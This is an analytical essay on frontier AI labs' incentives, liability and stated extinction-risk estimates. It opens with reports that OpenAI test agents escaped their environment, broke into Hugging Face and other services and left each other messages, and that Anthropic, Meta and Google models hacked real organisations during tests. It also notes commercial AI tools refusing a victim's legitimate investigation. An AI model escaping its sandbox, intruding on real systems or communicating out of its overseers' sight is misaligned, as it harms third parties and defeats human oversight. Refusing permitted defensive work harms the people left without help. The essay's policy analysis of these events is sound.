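In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company of about 200 people that hosts AI models and data for other developers. About 700 agents attacked it over six days, according to an investigation by the research group METR described in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were looking for a way to pass the test, and no one had told them to attack the company.

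The harm was small. The agents ran their own programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data. Forlini (2026) reported in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that they also broke into four other services. Amodei described the economic damage as minimal and noted that nobody was hurt.

Hugging Face found the break-in before OpenAI did. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet and leaving each other messages. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July. By then Hugging Face had already called the FBI, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations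 Deploying AI Agents*. OpenAI already had AI systems watching for misbehaviour in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It says that the monitoring it had in place by late August, improved with hindsight, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

Hugging Face had to do its own investigation. Commercial AI tools blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker, so its staff used a Chinese model they could run themselves. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, then asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and a public record of everything the agents did. OpenAI had agreed to neither by late July, and nothing obliged it to, as The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* pointed out.

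Delangue could have sued OpenAI. Liability for a rogue agent would probably fall on the company that built it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). But Delangue told CNN that Hugging Face did not want to sue and mentioned its lack of "legal resources", Novak (2026) reports in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*. Novak also saw no sign of a criminal investigation.

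OpenAI did bear costs of its own. Estimates gathered by Forlini put the computing power for its investigation at between $4 million and $15 million. Her best guess, $7 million, is about 1/16,000 of the investment OpenAI announced in February. The changes to its research probably cost more. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run in late August. The new safeguards add about 20 per cent to the computing needed for parts of its training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

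No court ordered these safeguards. OpenAI told reporters that they were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically, and it also had a more capable model on the way. Forlini suggests that OpenAI was also motivated by its upcoming share sale, because investors would want to know whether they could trust the company. If so, the hope of a good share price did more for safety than the threat of having to pay damages. But pressure from investors depends on publicity, and they may lose interest in break-ins as these become more common.

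OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review about 141,000 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Neither Anthropic nor the victims had noticed at the time, GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* reported. In one of the three cases, the model identified its target as real and stopped. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by September.

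Anthropic contacted the three organisations but did not name them, so outsiders cannot easily check what they lost or whether anyone compensated them. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

All four labs could easily have paid for harm on this scale, so the judgment-proof problem did not arise. The threat of damages was still weak, because victims have to discover the harm, learn who caused it and think a lawsuit worth the trouble. If only one victim in ten sues, a lab that should expect to pay $3 billion will expect to pay $300 million. A $300 billion disaster would attract far more lawyers than the Hugging Face break-in did, so this weakness probably matters most for small harms. Damages should work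 best when the harm is large enough that victims sue and small enough that the lab can pay.

Anthropic's victims learned of the break-ins because Anthropic investigated and told them, which is to its credit. Heavier damages could make the next lab less willing to search its own records, so a rule that raised damages without also requiring labs to keep and check those records might reduce disclosure without reducing break-ins.

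### If the founders would die too

A defender of the labs can answer that money is irrelevant in the worst case. If a lab's AI killed everyone, it would kill the founders, their staff and any children they have, so they have the strongest possible reason to be careful.

This is a good answer to the charge that lab leaders would knowingly end the world for profit. Nobody could enjoy the profits afterwards.

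But people accept some risk of death for a large enough reward, and the rewards at a frontier lab are enormous. At the offering price, each Anthropic founder's shares were worth roughly $20 billion. US government agencies value a life at around $13 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of a rule, so they would count a 1 per cent risk of death as a loss of about $130,000. Suppose a founder is far more cautious and would give up $100 million to avoid that risk. If releasing a model carried the same risk but raised the value of the founder's shares by 1 per cent, the founder would gain $200 million, and one who cared only about money and their own survival would release it.

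Everybody else would face the same 1 per cent risk, which means 80 million expected deaths among eight billion people. Hardly any of those people would get $200 million in return.

Real founders are not that selfish, and an extra $200 million means little to someone who already has $20 billion. The public may also gain a great deal. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If so, delay would also lead to deaths, and the gains would reach many more people than the labs' shareholders. Still, a 75-year-old with cancer and a healthy 20-year-old could reasonably disagree about how much risk to accept for a faster cure, and neither gets a say in the choice just because a founder faces the same danger.

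Shared danger also gives founders no incentive to prevent disasters they would survive. If an AI-assisted attack shut down hospitals, patients would die, while the people who built the model would most likely lose some money. For such harms, the labs' incentives still depend on damages, reputation and the law. Even the fear of extinction can deter labs less if each thinks its rivals will take the risk anyway.

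The fear of dying doesn't correct an honest mistake either. Pilots face the same danger as their passengers, but regulators still limit their working hours because a tired pilot who badly wants to land safely can misjudge the runway. A founder who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000 will accept the risk more readily than one who puts it at one in ten, even if both badly want to live.

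## Reading the odds of catastrophe that lab leaders give

In the AI field, a person's *p(doom)* is their stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. For years insiders mostly shared these numbers with each other. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the frontier labs of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Hubinger also said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

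Lab leaders had given similar warnings before. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but gave no odds. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, traces Amodei's well-known range of 10 to 25 per cent to a 2023 podcast. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has collected many other statements by company leaders, including several in which they play down the danger.

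The leaders have said more in 2026. Hassabis asked for safeguards in July, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*. After Coxon's resignation, an interviewer asked Altman about the 10 per cent figure, and Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026) gives his answer. Within days, Zuckerberg argued against slowing down (Kitson, 2026, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*). In November, Amodei (2026) replied at greater length to the whole debate in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

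| When | Who | Claim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and others | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Center for AI Safety |
| 2023 | Amodei | 10–25% chance of catastrophe | Häggström |
| September 2023 | Musk | There is "some chance" above zero that AI "will kill us all" | Future of Life Institute |
| 2024 | Musk | 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad" | Future of Life Institute |
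| 2024 | Zuckerberg | Deception by AI belongs with "longer-term theoretical risks" | Future of Life Institute |
| February 2025 | Sundar Pichai, Google | "The biggest risk could be missing out" | Future of Life Institute |
| 2025 | Amodei | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | Axios |
| October 2025 | Zhang Peng, Z.ai (China) | Signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public backs it | Future of Life Institute |
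| July 2026 | Hassabis | "Urgent action" needed in the "precious window" before AI reaches human level | TechRadar |
| September 2026 | Altman | Even a 10% risk of extinction by the end of the decade is "unacceptable", but he does not know how anyone could estimate it | Reuters |
| September 2026 | Zuckerberg | Labs have a "strong natural incentive" to align AI, because people won't use agents that disobey them | Kitson |
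| October 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Nolan |
| November 2026 | Amodei | The right choices can make the risks "very small" | Amodei |

Only Amodei and Musk gave percentages. Some senior staff have gone further than their employers. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

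### What the number leaves out

Readers first need to know which outcome the speaker means. Axios describes Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent as the chance of a catastrophic outcome, while Nolan describes the same range as the chance that AI destroys humanity. In the podcast, Amodei spoke of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, and he included misuse and conflict as well as failures of the AI. Extinction presumably accounts for some of the 10 to 25 per cent, but he didn't say how much.

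If the whole 10% to 25% range referred to extinction, the expected number of deaths among the eight billion people alive would be between 0.8 billion (0.10 × 8 billion) and 2 billion (0.25 × 8 billion). This is an average over possible futures in which either everyone dies this way or, more likely, no one does.

If "doom" also covers outcomes that people survive, expected deaths are lower. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, lists separate figures for death and for bad outcomes overall that Paul Christiano, who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave in 2023. He saw a 20 per cent chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46 per cent chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future by then. If the second figure includes the first, mass death makes up 20/46, or about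 43 per cent, of his bad outcomes. Applying that share to Amodei's range gives a 4 to 11 per cent chance of mass death, or 0.35 to 0.87 billion expected deaths even if "most humans" means everyone.

The other 57 per cent could include harms that a count of expected deaths leaves out, such as a permanent dictatorship or a world in which people live on but AI systems make the decisions. Scribner (2026) reports in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* that Altman names such a dictatorship and loss of control as the two ways AI could go "very badly".

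The annual risk an estimate implies also depends on its deadline. Hubinger's 10 per cent within a decade is about 1 per cent a year. Musk set no date, and 10 per cent over a century would be only about 0.1 per cent a year.

A legislator reading an estimate of catastrophe most needs to know what the speaker assumes governments and labs will do. Christiano made his assumption explicit in September 2026, when he warned that he expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment. Most p(doom) figures come with no such condition. *If Anyone Builds It* calls giving unconditional figures defeatist, because the same number may come from someone who thinks the world can't prevent catastrophe or from someone who thinks it can but won't.

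An adviser might put the risk of catastrophe at 30 per cent if the labs race and 5 per cent if governments enforce a careful pace, and think the two equally likely. Asked for a p(doom), the adviser would say 17.5 per cent. That single figure leaves out the useful part of the opinion, which is the 25-point difference between the two policies.

Finally, Amodei's and Musk's percentages concern AI as a whole, not the next model from their own labs. A single lab's hazard externality, the risk it imposes on others, may be much smaller. If the total would be 20 per cent with the lab and 19.5 per cent without it, the lab adds half a percentage point, or 40 million expected deaths. Amodei believes that Anthropic lowers the total. Whether it does depends largely on what its rivals would do if it stopped.

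### Guesses, and the standards for planes and reactors

The people who give odds of catastrophe cannot calculate them. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that led to modern AI, has put them at 10 to 20 per cent and also at more than 50 per cent. Axios reports that he told CNN anybody estimating such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Other researchers' estimates go as high as 99.99 per cent. A weather forecaster who gives a 10 per cent chance of rain can check that figure against a thousand past forecasts, but nobody has a record of predicting extinctions, so it would be a mistake to treat 10 per cent and 20 per cent as meaningfully different.

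A very rough guess can still be informative if it is far above the acceptable level of risk. US aviation regulators want any failure that could destroy an airliner to have a probability of about one in a billion per hour of flight. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guideline for damage to a reactor's core is less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Hubinger's figure amounts to about one in 100 per year, which is about a hundred times the reactor guideline. Per hour, it is roughly one in a million, or about a thousand times the aviation standard.

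Extinction would also be far worse than a plane crash, which kills a few hundred people, or the core damage at Three Mile Island in 1979, which killed nobody. Even if Hubinger's estimate were a hundred times too high, the chance of extinction would still be about as high as the chance of core damage that regulators allow for a reactor.

Medicine has no single limit on acceptable risk, because the patient gets the benefit and can usually refuse the treatment. Doctors use cancer drugs that occasionally kill patients, because the cancer is likely to kill them without treatment. Regulators are much stricter about products for healthy people. In 1999 the maker of RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, withdrew it from the US market after it caused a bowel blockage in roughly one in 10,000 infants.

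Engineers base reactor figures on tests and records of failed parts, while Hubinger's number is a judgement. That difference doesn't help the labs much, because a manufacturer that told regulators nobody could estimate its new airliner's chance of crashing would not get permission to carry passengers. Governments let early aviation continue when it was much more dangerous than it is today, but the people it killed were mostly pilots and passengers who had chosen to fly.

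### How much extinction risk growth could justify

People expect AI to bring much larger benefits than airliners and reactors do. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk would be worth accepting if AI made everyone much richer.

In Jones's simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption per person by a rate *g* and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. People should keep using AI as long as

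δ × v(c) ≤ g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption at the level *c*. For the United States, Jones takes a year of life to be worth about $250,000 and consumption to be about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and another dollar does less for them. They should stop when v(c) reaches g/δ.

Suppose AI brings growth of 10 per cent a year with a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction. The ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is then 10, so people should carry on until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six. How long that takes depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, which economists measure with γ (gamma).

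If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The value of life then rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before people should stop. That takes 40 years, and by then the total risk of extinction is one in three (1 − e^−0.4 ≈ 0.33). If γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much well-being as the one before, and people should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 per cent and the total risk is 4 per cent. If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, people should never start, because g/δ is 5, which is below 6.

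The difference is easiest to explain with unlimited wealth. In Jones's numbers, when γ is 2, the well-being of an average American is 6 today, 0 if they die and only 7 with unlimited wealth. Someone who gambles on unlimited wealth stakes 6 to win 1, and should refuse if the chance of dying is above one in seven, or 14 per cent. Jones's own limit is half that, about 7 per cent, because Americans can expect to get richer even without AI.

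Jones also works out the highest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting under several assumptions:

| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% annual growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ just above 1) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The figures in the last column are so much higher because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra purchases do. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and people weigh those extra years directly against the chance of dying.

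If γ is 2 or more, as many economists assume, no amount of money would justify a 10 to 25 per cent risk of extinction, but a doubling of the human lifespan might. Defenders of the labs therefore have a stronger case if they appeal to medical advances rather than economic growth.

Jones compares using AI with never using it, but waiting is also possible, and he notes that it may be best to delay until safety work has lowered the risk. About 60 million people die each year. If AI halved that number as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths. Since one percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million expected deaths, the delay would still save lives on average if it cut the risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points. The assumption favors the labs, since no technology could halve deaths immediately.

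Jones says his annual risks are made up for illustration, and his answers are very sensitive to the set-up. Giving more weight to future generations pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change pushes the acceptable risk above 90 per cent, because future people would live longer too. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk than his table allows.

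The model also implies that people should disagree about which gambles are worth taking. Someone in a poor country has less to lose and more to gain from growth, so they could sensibly accept a gamble that a rich American would turn down.

### Risking everything for other people

Häggström thinks the companies have no right to settle that disagreement on everyone's behalf. He imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it starts to lift and asks the family in the back whether to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would say no. Häggström argues that a lab releasing a new model has even more reason for restraint, because nobody knows the probability of catastrophe, eight billion lives are at risk, and the lab, unlike the driver, doesn't ask the people it endangers.

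Häggström accepts that some risk is tolerable, since even crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off a global disaster. But a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths, which he considers a lot for one product. He takes this figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions.

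The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept, and put his own at 2 per cent, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. At 2 per cent per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases (0.98^35 ≈ 0.49). This assumes that the risk from each release is independent. If the danger depends on something the models have in common, such as a flaw in how labs train them, surviving the first ten releases is some evidence that the next is safe, but only weak evidence if the first ten models were not capable enough to do much harm.

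The taxi story makes the benefit look trivial. It would be fairer to the labs if one passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the bridge, though the others might still refuse. Häggström asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He doesn't claim that each person should have a veto, which would block almost any large project. He also wants developers to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

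Amodei writes that the size of the risk of catastrophe from AI depends on how builders train their models, how well they can see inside them and whether they hold back a model that looks dangerous. He rejects the long-held picture of building AI as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He thinks AI can be built safely and says of Anthropic that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

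He is right that the odds are not fixed, and critics who want a halt make the same point when they object to a single p(doom). But this makes the builders more responsible for the danger than they would be if it were a matter of chance. It also leaves open who has to make the right choices. Anthropic controls its own training, but a rival's carelessness could still kill everyone.

The promise to stop is hard to rely on without some idea of what evidence would trigger it. Altman made a similar promise in September, when he said that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would stand up to investors if OpenAI needed to pause (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). He also rejects a 10 per cent risk but says he doesn't know how anyone could estimate the risk, so he could exceed that limit without knowing it.

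### Whether the warnings are marketing

Many people read Hubinger's post as "fear marketing", since it appeared weeks before Anthropic's share sale. The suspicion is reasonable because a company that calls its product dangerous also implies that the product is powerful, and strict rules might keep out smaller competitors.

The earliest warnings came from people who did not yet have an AI product to sell, which counts against the view that such warnings are marketing. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction within a year of reaching roughly human level. He answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Altman said in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Such fears did later help OpenAI attract donors and staff as a safer alternative to Google.

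Pichai, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lead companies with the most to sell, yet they mostly play down the danger of AI. If fear sold AI, they should be spreading it too. Nvidia sells chips to nearly all the labs, and Huang wants them to "run as fast as they can", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*. These men have an obvious interest in reassuring people, so their reassurance deserves the same suspicion as the warnings.

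The sceptics' best example is Altman, whose tone has changed with the circumstances. In 2023 he spoke of "lights out for all of us" and urged senators to license AI developers. By 2025, as the Future of Life Institute records, he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. According to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026), in July 2026 he thought AI probably wouldn't kill everyone, but he gave no number. Six weeks later, with the public alarmed, he called a 10 per cent risk unacceptable. He may have changed his mind each time, but his statements are poor evidence of what he believes.

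The response to California's SB 1047 in 2024 is evidence against the theory that most AI labs want regulation to shut out rivals. The bill, which the state legislature passed, would have required safety plans for the most expensive models and applied mainly to large companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Musk supported it, and Anthropic said after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The theory is harder to dismiss for Anthropic, because limits on how fast labs may advance could also protect the company in front.

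Anthropic's prospectus is a slightly better test of sincerity than an interview. The State of AI, a news site, observed in September that talk of extinction had done Anthropic little harm, because it set the company apart from its rivals, and that the company would soon have to describe the danger in a filing its officers and directors signed. Anthropic kept the warning in the prospectus and acknowledged that people within the company shared the concern. But after Hubinger's post, Anthropic could hardly have omitted the warning without risking lawsuits, and the warning did not put investors off.

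A lab leader's warning may be true whatever the motive behind it, so it helps to look at estimates from people with less to gain. Yoshua Bengio, a university researcher and one of the founders of modern AI, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at around 20 per cent in 2023. In a 2022 survey of 738 people who had attended leading AI conferences, 48 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Only about one in six of those invited replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. Even so, the fear was already common among researchers before ChatGPT was released, so the labs' marketing departments can't have invented it.

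## Testing the claim that someone worse would build it anyway

Coxon says people commonly ask why, if the warnings about AI are sincere, those who believe them are still building it. The usual answer, the *replacement argument*, is that if they stopped, someone less careful would build it instead. If this is right, a lab that does dangerous work can still make the world safer. But almost any lab can make the same argument about itself, so it needs checking.

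### How each lab found its worse builder

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an email that Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent Elon Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* shows that Altman wanted a "Manhattan Project for AI" with many of the top 50 or so researchers, start-up-style pay, and a nonprofit to hold the technology for the world.

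In June 2015 Altman suggested holding back a planned letter on regulation until the lab was under way, and Musk replied "Agree on all" (Internal Tech Emails, *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*). In November, according to emails that OpenAI later published, Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

Musk was worried about DeepMind and its head, Demis Hassabis. In a 2016 email quoted by Tom's Hardware, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if it won. In an email to Musk the next year, two of his OpenAI co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, mentioned his concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most mental tasks.) Musk later tried to make OpenAI part of his car company,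 Tesla, though he thought even Tesla had only a small chance of "being a counterweight to Google", according to emails described by Fortune (2024).

Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and later complained about what it had become (Fortune, 2023). He registered xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking labs to pause their largest training runs for at least six months. When xAI launched in July, he said he would pause superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic. Hagy (2023) described Musk and Altman as racing each other to build a safe superintelligence because both feared an unsafe one.

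Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI too. Amodei writes that the company set out to reduce the risk from everyone's AI by building its own carefully and getting other companies to do the same. In September 2026 he also argued that not building the technology could place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", which in practice mostly means China.

OpenAI began in 2015 as the safe alternative to DeepMind, which was seen as the worse builder even though one of its co-founders was already talking about human extinction in 2011. Anthropic and xAI later began as safe alternatives to OpenAI. A founder's fear of AI therefore doesn't reliably predict whether the next founder will trust what they build.

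The argument has four premises:

1. Someone will build the technology whether or not this lab does.
2. This lab is safer than whoever would otherwise lead.
3. Working at the frontier lets it influence other companies and governments.
4. Its arrival does not speed up the race so much that the extra danger cancels these gains.

### A break-even test

Suppose that without the lab, whichever rival led would carry a risk of catastrophe *r*. The lab would be *d* percentage points safer, and it has a chance *q* of leading if it joins. Its arrival also makes everyone hurry, which adds *a* points to the risk whoever leads. With the lab in the race, the total risk is

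q × (r − d) + (1 − q) × r + a = r − q × d + a

Joining therefore lowers the total only if

a < q × d

If a lab has a one-in-three chance of leading and its risk is 10 points lower than its rivals', it lowers the total risk by 3.3 points. If the rivals' risk is 20 per cent, for example, the total falls to 16.7 per cent before counting the risk from extra speed. Any acceleration that adds more than 3.3 points of risk makes the world worse off than if the lab had never existed.

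Those points can be converted into time. If each extra year of safety research before dangerous models arrive lowers the risk by 5 points, the lab would use up its whole allowance by bringing those models forward eight months. Amodei believes that an extra year or two now could "greatly reduce the risk", which implies that losing months now would add substantially to it. He also argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. On that view, a lab could have sped up AI progress early without adding much risk, provided the industry slowed down later.

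Influence changes the limit. If the lab's example makes its rivals *i* points safer, the public benefits even when a rival leads, and the condition becomes

a < q × d + (1 − q) × i

If the lab's presence makes rivals cut corners to keep up, *i* is negative.

| Chance of leading | Points safer than rivals would have been | Effect on rivals | Most risk the lab may add through speed |
|---|---|---|---|
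| 1 in 3 | 10 | None | 3.3 points |
| 1 in 2 | 10 | None | 5 points |
| 1 in 3 | 3 | None | 1 point |
| 1 in 3 | 10 | 2 points safer | 4.7 points |
| 1 in 3 | 10 | 2 points riskier | 2 points |
| 1 in 3 | 10 | 5 points riskier | 0 |

A lab's influence on its rivals matters most when the lab will probably not lead. If a lab that is 10 points safer has a one-in-ten chance of leading, its own safety adds 1 point to its allowance (10% of 10), while making its rivals 2 points safer adds 1.8 points (90% of 2).

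A lab that believes its rivals copy it also has less reason to get ahead of them. If they have copied nothing, raising the lab's chance of leading from a third to a half lowers the risk by 1.7 points. If they have already closed 8 points of the 10-point gap, the same increase lowers the risk by only 0.3. Amodei thinks that leading makes the copying stronger, which would restore some of the benefit of getting ahead, but he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

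This matters because Anthropic's position has changed. According to *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), Anthropic was at first unsure whether it should work on making models more capable at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and left about three months before writing the letter. By November 2026, Anthropic's model was first in the Artificial Analysis ranking. An argument that justified a small lab near the front does not automatically justify a large one in the lead, because the lab is now more likely to lead and adds more speed to the frontier.

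Comparing labs as they are now can easily overstate *d*. Anthropic's founders took safety expertise with them when they left OpenAI. In an invented example, OpenAI would have carried a 15 per cent risk had they stayed, but carries 20 per cent without them, while Anthropic carries 10. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of leading, an observer today would see the 10-point gap and conclude that Anthropic could add up to 3.3 points of risk by speeding up development before it made things worse. But the total is already 16.7 per cent, compared with 15 if nobody had left, so the split would have raised the risk even if it had sped up nothing. The founders might have had little influence at OpenAI had they stayed, but a fair test has to consider what the rival would have been like without the new lab.

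The formula also assumes that only the leading lab is dangerous. The models that broke into real companies' systems in 2026 came from four different labs, which cannot all have been leading. A new lab is another possible source of accidents like these. Even if it is careful, it lowers the total risk of such accidents only by making other labs safer or taking work away from them.

### Why the argument cannot hold for every lab

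OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each presented themselves as the better builder. For the argument to hold, a lab only has to be safer than the one it pushes out of the lead, so two of them could both be right about a much worse third. But at most one can be safer than both of the others.

Suppose three labs carry risks of 10, 15 and 20 per cent. Compared with the average of its two rivals, the safest lab is 7.5 points better, the middle one is level and the most dangerous is 7.5 points worse. These differences add up to zero, as they would for any three figures. If all three labs join the race because each reasons that someone worse would build it anyway, and each has an equal chance of leading, the public faces the average risk of 15 per cent plus whatever risk the hurry adds. Unless the labs make each other safer, the argument has no lasting effect except to speed up the race.

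Labs also do not join the race at random. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions the "unilateralist's curse", which means that when several people judge separately whether a step is safe, the least cautious one decides what happens. Something similar applies to founding a lab, since people who overrate their own carefulness are more likely to raise the money and start one than people who underrate it.

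Staff inside a lab may find it hard to correct this. *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (杨, 2026), a report on Zarkesh's letter for the Chinese site DoNews, gives an example. When OpenAI published data on how its models' errors fell during training, people at Anthropic were more inclined to see a competitive tactic than a sincere attempt to cooperate. Zarkesh's explanation is that if OpenAI was sincere, Anthropic would have had to ask whether its own pushing was still doing any good. This is one former employee's reading of colleagues' motives, but an assessor should still not take a lab's word for how much worse its rivals are, and should ask the rivals the same question.

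### Whether new labs sped up the race

Google did have the technology that Altman feared it would build first. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017. Google announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but kept it from the public. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google announced a rival within ten weeks. In April 2023, Google merged its two main AI research groups. OpenAI made Google move sooner than it had chosen to, and did not simply take a place that Google would otherwise have filled.

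That is good evidence about when products came out, but weaker evidence about when dangerous models will arrive. Computing power was getting cheaper anyway. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns, and they expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. Someone would probably have built systems like today's in the end. But the replacement argument holds only if someone would have built them at about the same time, because a delay would have given safety researchers more time to work.

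Altman's plan to hire many of the 50 best researchers makes it harder to say that OpenAI did little to speed up AI development. Employers can replace an ordinary applicant, but few people can do this work. A project that gathers a large share of them and pays them like start-up founders is likely to build the technology sooner than they would have elsewhere.

Anthropic's early history is better evidence for the labs' claim. The company had a version of Claude in 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later and set one off anyway. Anthropic's restraint delayed the race very little, as the replacement argument predicts.

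According to 杨, Zarkesh now thinks Anthropic has accelerated the race, and that pressure from it may have led OpenAI and Google to focus more on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Chinese companies may also have gained through *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. These are an insider's judgements, and nobody has measured the effects. But if Zarkesh is right about OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's influence on them has been partly negative, as in the lower rows of the table.

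### Whether rivals copied good practices

Anthropic answers that competition can also push labs towards safety, and it calls this a *race to the top*. Amodei describes three ways this could happen. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, they can match responsible practices to compete for staff, and the public can oversee AI better once it has read detailed analyses of the risks.

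The competition for staff is the most concrete. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits have done so, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. This is a plausible account of how managers behave, but Amodei has a strong interest in believing it. He also calls the practice only "X", so outsiders cannot check whether the other companies changed anything.

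The usual example of copying is the safety framework, a document that ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Dubach notes the resemblance in *Two Anthropics* but says that regulatory pressure on all three labs could explain it. The dates are consistent with both copying and regulatory pressure. The British government had asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024 sixteen companies promised governments they would write such frameworks.

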